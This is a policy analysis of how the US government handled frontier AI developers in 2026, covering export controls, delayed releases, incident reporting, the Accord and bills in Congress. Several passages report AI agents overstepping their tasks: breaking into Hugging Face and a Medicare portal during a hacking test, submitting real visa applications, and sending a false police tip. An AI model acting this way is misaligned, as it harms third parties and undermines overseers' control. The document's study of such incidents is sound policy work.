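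Anthropic got its model back by giving officials part of what they had first asked for. It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The public cannot check this claim against CAISI's own assessments, because White House officials told CAISI that same month to stop publishing them.

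Lutnick gave a broader reason for lifting the controls. In a letter quoted by ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". The company also promised to give the government earlier and wider access to its most capable models before release, and computing power for testing and research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

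Part of the trouble was that the two sides had no common way to measure a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on added ability and range of attacks, but perhaps high on ease of use, since asking a model to fix some code takes no special skill. With such a scale, officials and Anthropic could have debated the finding's severity using the same measures, though officials would still have had to decide what score justifies a shutdown.

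There is little sign of NSC involvement in this episode. Anthropic listed the parts of the government it had worked with over the previous ten weeks, while officials were developing the approach behind Executive Order 14409. The list includes the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and Commerce departments, and "relevant national security agencies". It does not name the NSC staff, though officials may well have consulted them.

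### OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had followed these events when it prepared to launch GPT-5.6. It showed the government what the model could do, and the government asked it to start with a limited release. On 26 June, OpenAI gave the model to what it called a "small group of trusted partners" and told the government who they were. Commerce relaxed the controls on Mythos 5 the same day (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*).

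It is unclear who in the government made the request. The passages Mayer Brown quotes from the announcement refer only to "the government" and "the Administration", and they cite no legal power. Mayer Brown does not name the developer, but the date and details match GPT-5.6. The voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 did not exist yet. As far as the announcement shows, OpenAI simply agreed to what officials asked.

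The government's reasons were probably similar to those an administration official had given Axios two weeks earlier. The official said that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration, so that it could make sure the national security agencies' defences were ready. A limited release also gives defenders a head start.

OpenAI called the limited release it had agreed to a "short-term step" and "the strongest path to broader availability" in the following weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models. That wording suggests OpenAI would have preferred to launch at once but thought cooperating would be faster than arguing.

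The wait was short. Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch by 8 July, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public the next day. The word "cleared" is awkward because the administration's own order had ruled out compulsory licensing five weeks earlier. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait for approval, but it released the model only after officials were satisfied.

It is also unclear what the 13 days achieved, because officials published no account of what the partners found or repaired. A bank might need most of two weeks just to get its own security staff to approve a new tool. The delay was short for what it achieved if the partners fixed serious flaws, but if they had barely started, it mainly established that a company should ask before launching.

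### What a refusal costs

The consequences of refusing depended heavily on which power the government used. As a customer, the Defense Department could stop buying from Anthropic and make its contractors stop too, but it could not make the company remove its two limits. More than eight months after Hegseth's notices, Anthropic still had those limits. It had won a ruling in one court and had a request pending in another. A company that does not need military revenue can keep refusing for a long time.

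By contrast, Anthropic could not realistically refuse to follow the export controls, because a company that ignores a licence requirement risks criminal penalties. It could complain, but it still had to comply. Suing would not have helped in time either. The D.C. Circuit ruled on the Pentagon's designation 205 days after Hegseth's notices, when Fable 5 had already been back on sale for almost three months. Fable 5 was off sale for 18 days, which a large developer can survive, but a start-up with only one model might not be able to pay its staff if it lost sales for that long.

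OpenAI's experience suggests that officials may seldom need to use these powers once they have shown that they are willing to. On the morning of 12 June, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw a model but could not persuade it. Two weeks later, OpenAI complied with a request, and its lawyers almost certainly knew about the letter to Anthropic. One person familiar with the Anthropic order had predicted this to Axios, calling it a "de-facto licensing regime". A request also leaves a company with very little to challenge in court, because it would have to show that officials had threatened it. OpenAI has never said that they did.

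OpenAI may also have agreed with the request. It knew what GPT-5.6 could do, and a careful company might have chosen a limited release without pressure, as Anthropic had done with Mythos in April. Outsiders cannot tell how much of OpenAI's decision came from prudence and how much from fear of receiving a similar letter.

The June order also had drawbacks for the government. Fortune reported that it alarmed politicians around the world and strengthened calls for "sovereign AI", systems that a country controls itself. A hospital in Germany that lost access to Fable 5 overnight has a reason to choose a less capable model that the US government cannot switch off. If many customers did that, American developers would lose revenue and Commerce would lose the influence that made the order effective.

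Anthropic also faced opposite demands from two departments. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that by 12 June the company was both on a Pentagon blacklist and subject to a Commerce licence requirement. The Defense Department feared that Claude would refuse too many requests, while Commerce feared that Fable 5 would refuse too few. A developer could satisfy both by building one version for the military and another for the public, but someone in the government would have to tell it which requests each version should refuse.

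In its statement on the June order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process that is set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Just Security concluded that unless the administration is willing to consider broader safety rules, Commerce may be able to respond to the next emergency only with another private letter to a single company.

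## What do companies report after a security incident, and what have they promised?

Officials learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak from Amazon. Governments learned about several other AI incidents in 2026 in similarly haphazard ways, from a victim, outside researchers, or the developer weeks after the event. No general federal law required a developer to report that its model had got into someone else's systems. In September six companies promised to check their models more closely, but their agreement carries no penalties.

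### How governments found out

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until four days later, on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

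Nolan noted that by 6 August OpenAI had publicly explained how the agents coordinated. On 26 August METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its own investigation. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, reports in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that OpenAI also notified authorities in the European Union. It is unclear when OpenAI first notified a US federal agency.

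The dates for five other cases vary widely.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected authority heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents access an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September |
| OpenAI agents probe US government websites | Summer | Unclear | Unclear; OpenAI disclosed it publicly in late September |
| Suspected AI agents try to hack Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | No developer confirmed | 28 September |
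| An Anthropic model sends a false murder tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
| An Anthropic model files 20 US visa applications | 19 in August, one in May | Late September | 8 October |

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government about the access to the Medicare portal 84 days after it happened, and at least ten days after learning of it. Unless Australian officials had spotted the access themselves, they could not check what the agents had seen until OpenAI told them.

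In the Canadian case, the warning came from Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI. The attempts apparently failed. Transluce could not confidently link them to OpenAI but said they were consistent with activity it had recently attributed to the company's agents, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings. Requiring developers to report incidents would not have helped Canada much, because no developer had yet recognised the agents as its own.

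The Philadelphia tip did no damage because a spam filter caught it before it reached investigators. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police, according to the dates in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). A reporting deadline would shorten only the nine days. To shorten the 72, a company has to monitor what its models do, and Anthropic found most of its cases only because it began reviewing old test transcripts in July.

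In the visa case, the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When that copy failed to load, the model found and submitted the real form on a State Department website, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of the applications and said its systems had not been compromised. PJ Media, a conservative outlet, dates the 19 August applications to 2025. If that is right, more than a year passed before Anthropic noticed them. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) gives the months but no year.

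### Which laws required notice?

American cybersecurity laws mostly put the duty to report on the victim of an attack. Suppose an agent escapes from an AI company's test and copies patient records from a chain of hospitals. Several rules could require the hospitals to report it:

- Under a 2022 law on critical infrastructure, they might have to tell CISA within 72 hours. That duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect.
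- Under federal health-privacy rules, they would have to tell the health department, within 60 days if the breach affected 500 or more people.
- If the chain's shares trade publicly, it would have four business days to disclose the incident after deciding that it was material, meaning important to investors.

The AI company might not have to report anything to the federal government under these rules, because nobody broke into its own systems. But it would have the logs of what the agent did, which the hospitals and CISA would badly need.

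Contracts can also require companies to report incidents. Defence contractors generally have 72 hours to report a cyber incident that affects the military information they hold. This requirement would not clearly cover an AI agent that attacked a third party without affecting the contractor's own data.

The known facts of the 2026 cases fit these rules poorly. OpenAI was still privately held in July, so the four-day disclosure rule for public companies did not apply to it. The false tip in Philadelphia was hardly a cyber incident in the ordinary sense. California's law was written for AI developers, but state officials said the Hugging Face breach, the most serious case, did not meet its threshold for mandatory reporting. The European rules did lead to a notification, but GovAI points out that they do not require an independent investigation afterwards.

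The FTC can demand information that companies don't volunteer. Its chairman, Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. The law firm Baker Botts expects him to compel executives to testify and produce documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). The testimony and documents may establish what happened in July, but they would come far too late to help a hospital during an attack.

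### The demand for immediate reports

On 9 October, hours after Anthropic told the Super Intelligence Force about the visa applications and other incidents, the force's leaders said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair the harm, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and prevent a repeat. They said that this "notification and remediation process is not optional".

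Curi and colleagues noted that the statement did not explain how officials would enforce the demand or what penalties companies would face. The statement also cited no statute. The leaders referred to a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading developers, apparently meaning the Accord, but they addressed their demand to all AI companies, including those that had signed no agreement. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

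The demand could make companies report faster, since the leaders objected mainly to late notice and poor repairs. It could also discourage them from reviewing old transcripts, because a company that doesn't look has nothing to report. Anthropic had searched its own records and reported what it found, and officials responded by publicly describing "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Anthropic was already worried about its treatment. It warned investors that government bodies could selectively target it in a registration statement for its planned share sale that same month, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*.

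American aviation regulators deal with this problem by waiving some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. Officials could offer AI companies similar waivers for minor incidents and still punish companies that hide serious ones.

On 15 October the Force told Emil Michael to design the reporting process, but he does not appear to have published a protocol by early December. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* on 30 November that companies still decided how, when and what to report. So the Force had demanded immediate reports before telling companies which office to call, how many hours they had, or how serious an incident had to be to require a report.

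### What counts as an incident?

The day after Michael received his assignment, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The agencies recommend that companies notify the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, and confirm that they have contained the problem before their agents resume work.

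The agencies also defined a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the operator's ability to oversee it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of such an incident, rather than the target, as a computer system is in an ordinary cyber incident. The definition could cover an unauthorised payment or a message to an outsider as well as a break-in. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

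The Hugging Face attack clearly fits the definition. The visa applications probably do too, because the model left its practice form for a live website, though a company could argue that 20 incomplete forms were not "significant". The Philadelphia case is harder to classify because Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, so submitting a form was arguably part of its instructions. Two companies could apply the same definition in good faith and still disagree about whether to call the police.

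If an outsider tricks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the event is not primarily a control incident. Michael's system is also supposed to cover hacks and jailbreaks, so he cannot use the agencies' definition alone and would need a second category for attacks by people.

In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) argues that the recent failures came from faulty test environments, which years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented, and not from models outsmarting the people overseeing them. He suggests that Congress could create a reporting regime. If he is right about the cause, a useful report would describe how the company set up the test as well as what the model did, so that other companies could check their own test environments for the same fault.

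### The Accord's four layers

The Accord deals mainly with what happens inside a company before and after such a failure. Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business) signed it on 29 September. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

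Suppose an agent in training repeatedly tries to reach websites it has no permission to use. Based on Baker Botts' summary, each of the Accord's four layers has a different job:

1. **Internal controls** should detect the attempts. They track whether models behave as intended in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from getting into systems in unintended ways.
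2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work. It might discover that somebody had switched off the alarm for overnight training runs, and have it turned back on.
3. **Outside auditors** test the controls and alarms independently, in case the internal team missed something or did not want to report it.
4. **An independent committee of the board** reads both sets of findings and makes managers fix the problems.

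This could shorten the 72 days in a case like Philadelphia, because it would be somebody's job to notice. But the findings from these four layers go to the board, and Baker Botts mentions no duty to pass them on to the government, so Michael's protocol would have to provide for that.

Baker Botts says the first layer applies "during training and deployment". Many of the 2026 incidents happened during tests, so a company that read those words narrowly could leave out testing, the activity that caused the most trouble.

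The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", imposes no penalty on a company that skips a layer. The board committee can discipline managers, but no one has the job of disciplining a board that ignores its auditor. Officials could pressure the company in other ways, as they did with Anthropic in June. The FTC could also act if a company deceived its customers, for example by advertising an audit that never took place. A company that openly withdrew from the Accord would be harder to accuse of deception than one that only pretended to comply.

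### The deadlines set in December

On 3 December, members of the Force met representatives of all six signatories and agreed on dates for the main promises. Reuters reported the dates from a White House statement.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
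| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. The dates give outsiders something to check, and a company that has no auditor on 1 January will have to explain why.

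The deadlines fall in an awkward order. A company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the minimum standards the auditor will check it against. The board committee may then meet on the day those standards are due, too early for much evidence of whether anyone is following them. The first meetings will probably be about plans, and a board would need to meet again in the spring to learn whether the controls caught anything.

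It is also unclear whether the six companies will share one set of minimum standards or each write its own. If each writes its own, a company with easy standards could pass its audit while a competitor with stricter ones failed.

### Can securities law make the promises count?

According to Curi, Scott Kupor, one of the Force's vice chairs, and other officials believe that outside audits and direct reports to boards carry severe consequences under securities law that can rival those of traditional government oversight. Their argument is stronger than the phrase "morally binding" suggests. Once an auditor tells directors in writing that the controls failed, the company can't easily claim it didn't know. If it then assures investors that its controls work, the Securities and Exchange Commission could bring a case, and shareholders who lost money could sue, using the auditor's report as evidence.

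This applies most clearly to Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia, whose shares trade publicly. Anthropic has moved closer to their position, because a company that sells shares to the public can be liable for material errors in its registration statement even if it did not mean to mislead anyone. Private companies also must not defraud the investors who buy their shares, but they publish much less, so there are fewer statements to challenge.

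However, securities law protects investors. If a company truthfully told them that its auditor had found weak controls and that it would launch its model anyway, they would have little ground to claim deception. A water utility that the model later attacked could not use securities law to recover its losses. The damage also has to matter to the share price, and a break-in that ruins a small clinic may be too small to affect the share price of a company worth a trillion dollars.

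The officials' argument also depends on the auditor finding the problem and writing it down. Under the Accord, the company hires the auditor, so it could choose a friendly firm, decline to renew a critical firm's contract, or limit what the auditor may examine. Baker Botts reports that some commentators have questioned how strict and clear the controls are.

Financial auditors face similar pressure because their clients pay them too. For public companies, Congress responded in 2002 by making independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor and by creating a body to inspect audit firms. Baker Botts mentions no comparable rules in the Accord. The signatories could still adopt the first rule by letting their new board committees choose the auditors.

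Limits on what an auditor may examine are harder to detect than a company's choice of a friendly auditor. An auditor could truthfully report that the controls on a company's released products worked, even if its contract barred it from examining the test servers where an attack like the one on Hugging Face would begin. Readers could spot the omission only if the company published the auditor's terms along with the result.

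## How does coordination differ from regulation?

Regulation in the full sense has five features: a legal duty on a company, a public rule that sets out the duty, a fixed process for making the rule, a penalty for breaking it, and possible court review. The federal government's dealings with AI companies in 2026 mostly lacked several of these features, although some of the government's background powers had more of them.

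Suppose officials want a month to test each new frontier model before its developer sells it. To require this by regulation, they would need Congress to pass a law and have an agency fill in the details. The agency would publish a draft rule, and a developer could object that a month is too long for a minor update. The agency would have to consider the objection before issuing the final rule. A developer that skipped the test could then be fined, and it could ask a judge to decide whether the agency had gone further than Congress allowed.

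An official who wants the same month through coordination asks for it, and the developer can offer two weeks instead or refuse. Neither side has to publish the agreement, and a competitor may get different terms. The official cannot penalize the developer for backing out, but the developer has no formal decision to appeal if the official becomes hostile.

One executive order can lead to both coordination and regulation. Eight days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, CISA told civilian agencies how to decide which software flaws to repair first, using criteria such as whether attackers have already exploited a flaw and whether they could automate the attack. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* calls this the clearest enforceable measure for civilian agencies that has followed the order. The agencies must comply with it, but AI companies can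 decline the model review set up under the same order.

The table compares the main arrangements on the five features.

| Arrangement and status | Legal duty on the company? | Public terms? | Who makes it | Penalty for refusing | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements, since 2024 | No | In part | CAISI and each company | None | Little to review |
| Review framework under Executive Order 14409, since August 2026 | No | No | Federal officials | None in the order | No right to sue under the order |
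| The Accord, signed September 2026 | No | Yes | Trump and six companies | None | Little to review |
| Contract term | Yes, for a supplier that signs | Often not | Agency and supplier | Loss of the contract | Yes, as a contract dispute |
| Export control | Yes | General rules are public; letters to one company are not | Commerce | Fines, or prison for deliberate violations | Narrow |
| Reporting duty of 2023, ended January 2025 | Yes | Yes | The president and Commerce, under the Defense Production Act | Fines or prison under that act | Possible |
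| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes | Yes | State legislature | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Yes | Yes | State legislature | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Yes |
| Illinois' SB 315, enacted in 2026 | Yes | Yes | State legislature | State enforcement | Yes |
| EU AI Act on general-purpose models, enforceable since August 2026 | Yes | Yes | European Parliament and member governments | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |

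Export controls are the hardest to classify as coordination or regulation. The Commerce Department can threaten prison for violations, yet it can impose a control on a single company by private letter, as it did to Anthropic in June. The company must then comply as it would with a regulation, but with little of the usual protection. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) accepts that the June order may have been wise but objects that officials had to improvise it from powers designed for other purposes, with "no due process for the affected company".

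### State and European rules

Under SB 53, large AI developers in California must publish a document explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's deadline will be 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Those audits had not begun when Bullock wrote in July.

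A legal duty does not guarantee useful information. Bullock points to xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a safety document that describes its practices only in cursory, general terms. The state has no realistic way to make xAI disclose more. New York's financial regulator will have some power to write more detailed rules, but the Illinois law does not explicitly give any agency that power. Auditors in Illinois therefore only have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and the companies they audit pay them. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The Accord, which is voluntary, has much the same weakness as the Illinois law.

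Definitions can also leave large gaps. California's SB 53, for example, counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The agents in the Hugging Face breach hurt nobody, so the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold.

The European Union has stronger powers. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's general threshold. Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and fine the developer. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

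Companies do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, however. A government can regulate AI companies quite strictly without licensing. European officials also use a voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show how they meet their legal duties. A company that refuses to sign still has those duties, so its refusal harms the public less than a refusal to join the American framework would.

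### Why many decisions skip public rule-making

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out how federal agencies normally make rules. An agency has to publish its proposal, take comments and explain its final choice. A court can strike down a rule that the agency cannot justify.

The president does not have to follow this process, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that he is not an "agency" under the act. Trump could therefore sign the June order without notice and in private, as Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* describes. But an agency that turns a president's order into binding rules for companies usually has to ask for comments. Commerce did so in September 2024, when it proposed lasting rules for the reporting duty in Biden's order, but Trump rescinded that order before Commerce had finished.

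Congress has exempted military and foreign affairs functions from the comment process. In the Export Control Reform Act, it also exempted most export-control decisions from both that process and the ordinary form of court review. Taking comments on a proposed chip ban, for example, would give Chinese buyers time to stockpile the chip before the ban took effect. A company can still argue in court that Commerce violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but it can't make the usual claim that the department's reasons were too weak.

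The stockpiling argument works less well for a model that customers use over the internet, since they can't store up access to it. A foreign spy service could still use the model heavily during a comment period, so some urgent decisions would need an exemption anyway. But urgency does not explain why the terms must stay private afterwards. On 16 November, Commerce issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Interim rules usually take effect before the public can comment, but other companies can read them and see whether they apply.

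Another reason the voluntary review is not subject to the public comment process is that nonbinding guidance does not require it. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the public will have no chance to comment on the NSA's classified criteria.

An agency can lose this exemption if it treats guidance as binding. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), a federal appeals court set aside guidance on monitoring air pollution because the Environmental Protection Agency was using it as a binding rule. A developer could make the same argument if officials punished companies for staying out of the model review. The developer would need evidence of the punishment, though, and the government would probably reply that the review is a military function.

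### When does a request become coercion?

Officials may ask a company for something, argue with it and criticise it in public. But they violate the First Amendment if they use threats to make it suppress speech they could not lawfully ban.

The leading case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), concerned a Rhode Island commission meant to protect young people from objectionable books. The commission could not fine or prosecute anyone. It sent a book distributor lists of titles, thanked him in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what he had done about the books, and the distributor stopped selling them. The Supreme Court did not accept that he had complied voluntarily and ruled against the commission.

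The case matters for AI companies because the pressure came from a body with no power to punish. The Super Intelligence Force can't punish companies either, but one of its vice chairs runs the FTC, which is investigating several AI companies.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) brought the doctrine up to date. The National Rifle Association claimed that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had privately offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this would be unconstitutional if true. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider:

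- the official's choice of words and tone
- whether the official has power over the company
- whether the company understood the words as a threat
- whether the official mentioned bad consequences for refusing

No single factor decides a case. A plaintiff who wins on the principle may also get little relief. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

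An official might phone a developer a week before it launches a model. If she asks the company to wait because banks need two more weeks to repair their systems, she is only persuading. If she adds that her colleagues at Commerce have been asking about the company's foreign customers, she has hinted at consequences the government can impose, and the call sounds like a threat. The company might still lose a free-speech case, because her aim is to protect banks and courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. Its case would be much stronger if she also told the chief executive to stop criticising the president's AI policy, since she would then be using the same threat to silence an opinion.

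The events of June 2026 were less clear than that last example. Before Commerce imposed the export controls, Treasury Secretary Bessent pressed Anthropic to take its models down voluntarily, according to The Straits Times. The government clearly had power over Anthropic, and its 90-minute ultimatum made the threat hard to miss. But the stated purpose was to address a security flaw, so the company's better argument would have been that Commerce lacked the authority to issue the order. The Straits Times also reports that Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act as leverage in the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic. This threat was more explicit, although the dispute concerned the uses of a product as well as the company's views.

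OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 would make a weaker case. Nobody has reported that an official threatened the company, and its lawyers' knowledge of what happened to Anthropic is not a threat. A customer who lost early access would have an even weaker case. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that people who blamed federal officials for social media companies' decisions to remove posts could not sue, because they could not show that official pressure, rather than the companies' own judgment, had caused the harm. OpenAI may likewise have wanted a limited release anyway.

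A company can therefore have good reason to fear refusing the review even if no official has broken the law. Other companies' participation may add to the pressure. Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary schemes tend to "harden into de facto standards of care" once most of an industry joins. By early October, according to Curi, top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all gone through the government's review. If another developer skipped the review and thieves later used its model to break into a bank, the bank's lawyers would ask why the developer had skipped it.

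### What can coordination do better?

Coordination can move faster than regulation. Officials can arrange a test by phone, and the agencies designed the voluntary framework in two months. Congress spent most of 2026 discussing bills. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China", according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

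Coordination can also produce things that would be hard to put into a rule, such as the nuclear classifier that Anthropic and the NNSA built together. A regulator could have ordered Anthropic to install a filter, but an order probably wouldn't have produced the same cooperation. Engineers may also speak more freely to testers who can't fine their employer.

Kupor's main argument is that the technology changes too fast for fixed rules. The AI Kill Switch Act illustrates his concern. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers an incident only if it happens outside structured testing and involves a system the company offers to others. The breach that prompted the bill began in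 a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

Lieu could fix that problem by changing a few lines, however, and Congress can leave the details to an agency that revises them as models change. Bullock considers this rule-making power the most valuable part of the federal proposals, because state governments have much less capacity to regulate a complex industry. He also warns that courts have become sceptical of agencies that read broad powers into vague laws, so Congress would have to say clearly what the agency may do when a company's safeguards are inadequate.

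Coordination is quicker to set up than regulation, but it isn't necessarily quicker to use, which weakens the argument for it based on speed. The fastest government action of 2026, the order that took Fable 5 offline within a day, relied on a legal power. Companies that could choose when to report were often slow, as OpenAI was with the Australian Medicare portal. A statute can also include emergency powers.

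Secret information doesn't require a voluntary system either. The NSA could keep its test questions classified even if a law required every developer to take the test. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who wants such a law, argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Secrecy is a reason to have cleared officials do the testing, whether it is voluntary or mandatory.

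Some voluntary cooperation may need a change in the law, although David Sacks told AI companies in September to regulate themselves and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". A company can slow down on its own, but competitors that agree to delay their products risk breaking antitrust law. For that reason, one of the proposals CBS News lists would waive antitrust law for agreements on safety standards.

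### What can rules do better?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 12 September that the best way to slow development is to regulate all American frontier companies, because regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". When delays are voluntary, a company that postpones a launch for a month may lose customers to one that does not. Regulation removes that advantage by requiring both to wait.

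The government's own agreements had such a gap. Biometric Update, citing Reuters, reported after the June order that Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to give officials early access to its models. Meta later signed the Accord, so persuasion may have worked eventually. But persuasion may take too long when officials need to know about a dangerous model before its release.

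Amodei has an interest in rules that slow his competitors, and the government had treated his company more harshly than any of them, but neither fact makes his argument wrong. Semafor reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was also promoting proposals for mandatory review in June, even though his company was already sharing models voluntarily. The two rivals may want mandatory review so that they don't fall behind by being careful. They may also expect the paperwork to be harder for smaller firms.

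Exempting small firms would address that last concern but leave some unwilling companies uncovered. The rules Anthropic proposed in June would cover only developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A small company with an unusually good hacking model would fall outside them. In practice, a Chinese developer whose weights anyone can download would too, because American officials could do little to enforce a penalty.

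Civil liberties advocates support rules for a different reason. They want limits on what the government does with its access, and they want the public to be able to examine the government's reasons. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) criticises the nine closed-door AI forums that Senator Chuck Schumer organised in 2023, because neither the press nor the public could assess what technology executives told senators. It calls for open hearings instead. The article is about Congress, but its objection applies even more strongly to a model review with unpublished terms. Biometric Update adds that the June order created no broader protections for privacy or against discrimination, and no way to challenge a decision that a model is covered.

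These two arguments can conflict. Suppose Congress required every developer to give the NSA its models and let the agency keep all the terms secret. This would meet Amodei's demand for equal coverage, because no company could refuse. But the public would know no more than before, and an intelligence agency would have more power. Under the civil liberties argument, the rules should also bind officials, for example by limiting how long the NSA may keep a model and banning the agency from using it for unrelated surveillance.

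Rules also need people to enforce them. A legal duty to submit every model would not by itself give CAISI more testers. Bullock argues that the federal government should start building this expertise now, because it can't do so in the middle of a crisis. He also doubts that Commerce would prioritize the work under Lutnick, who has been sceptical of concerns about AI safety. A hostile or indifferent secretary could leave a good law largely unenforced, but a later secretary could enforce it without waiting for Congress.

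Even people who write AI laws see a use for voluntary agreements. In September, the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws called on AI companies to agree to slow down together until safety research catches up (Office of Sen. Scott Wiener, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*). Such a pact could begin before any legislature voted on a similar law. But the sponsors also wanted outsiders to verify it, which suggests that they did not want to rely on the companies' word.

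### The bills in Congress

Several bills would make voluntary testing a legal requirement or give officials a clear power to stop a model. None had become law by early December 2026. The table shows each bill's last reported status.

| Bill | What companies would have to do | Power to stop a model | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Give the NSA access before release | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations | In two House committees, November |
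| Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061) | Register models and give the NSA their weights 21 days before release | Daily fines while a model stays available | Introduced in the Senate, July |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Submit safety data to the Energy Department | No deployment without compliance | No vote reported |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Undergo outside audits and report incidents | Emergency order from the commerce secretary | A sponsor was rewriting it, November |
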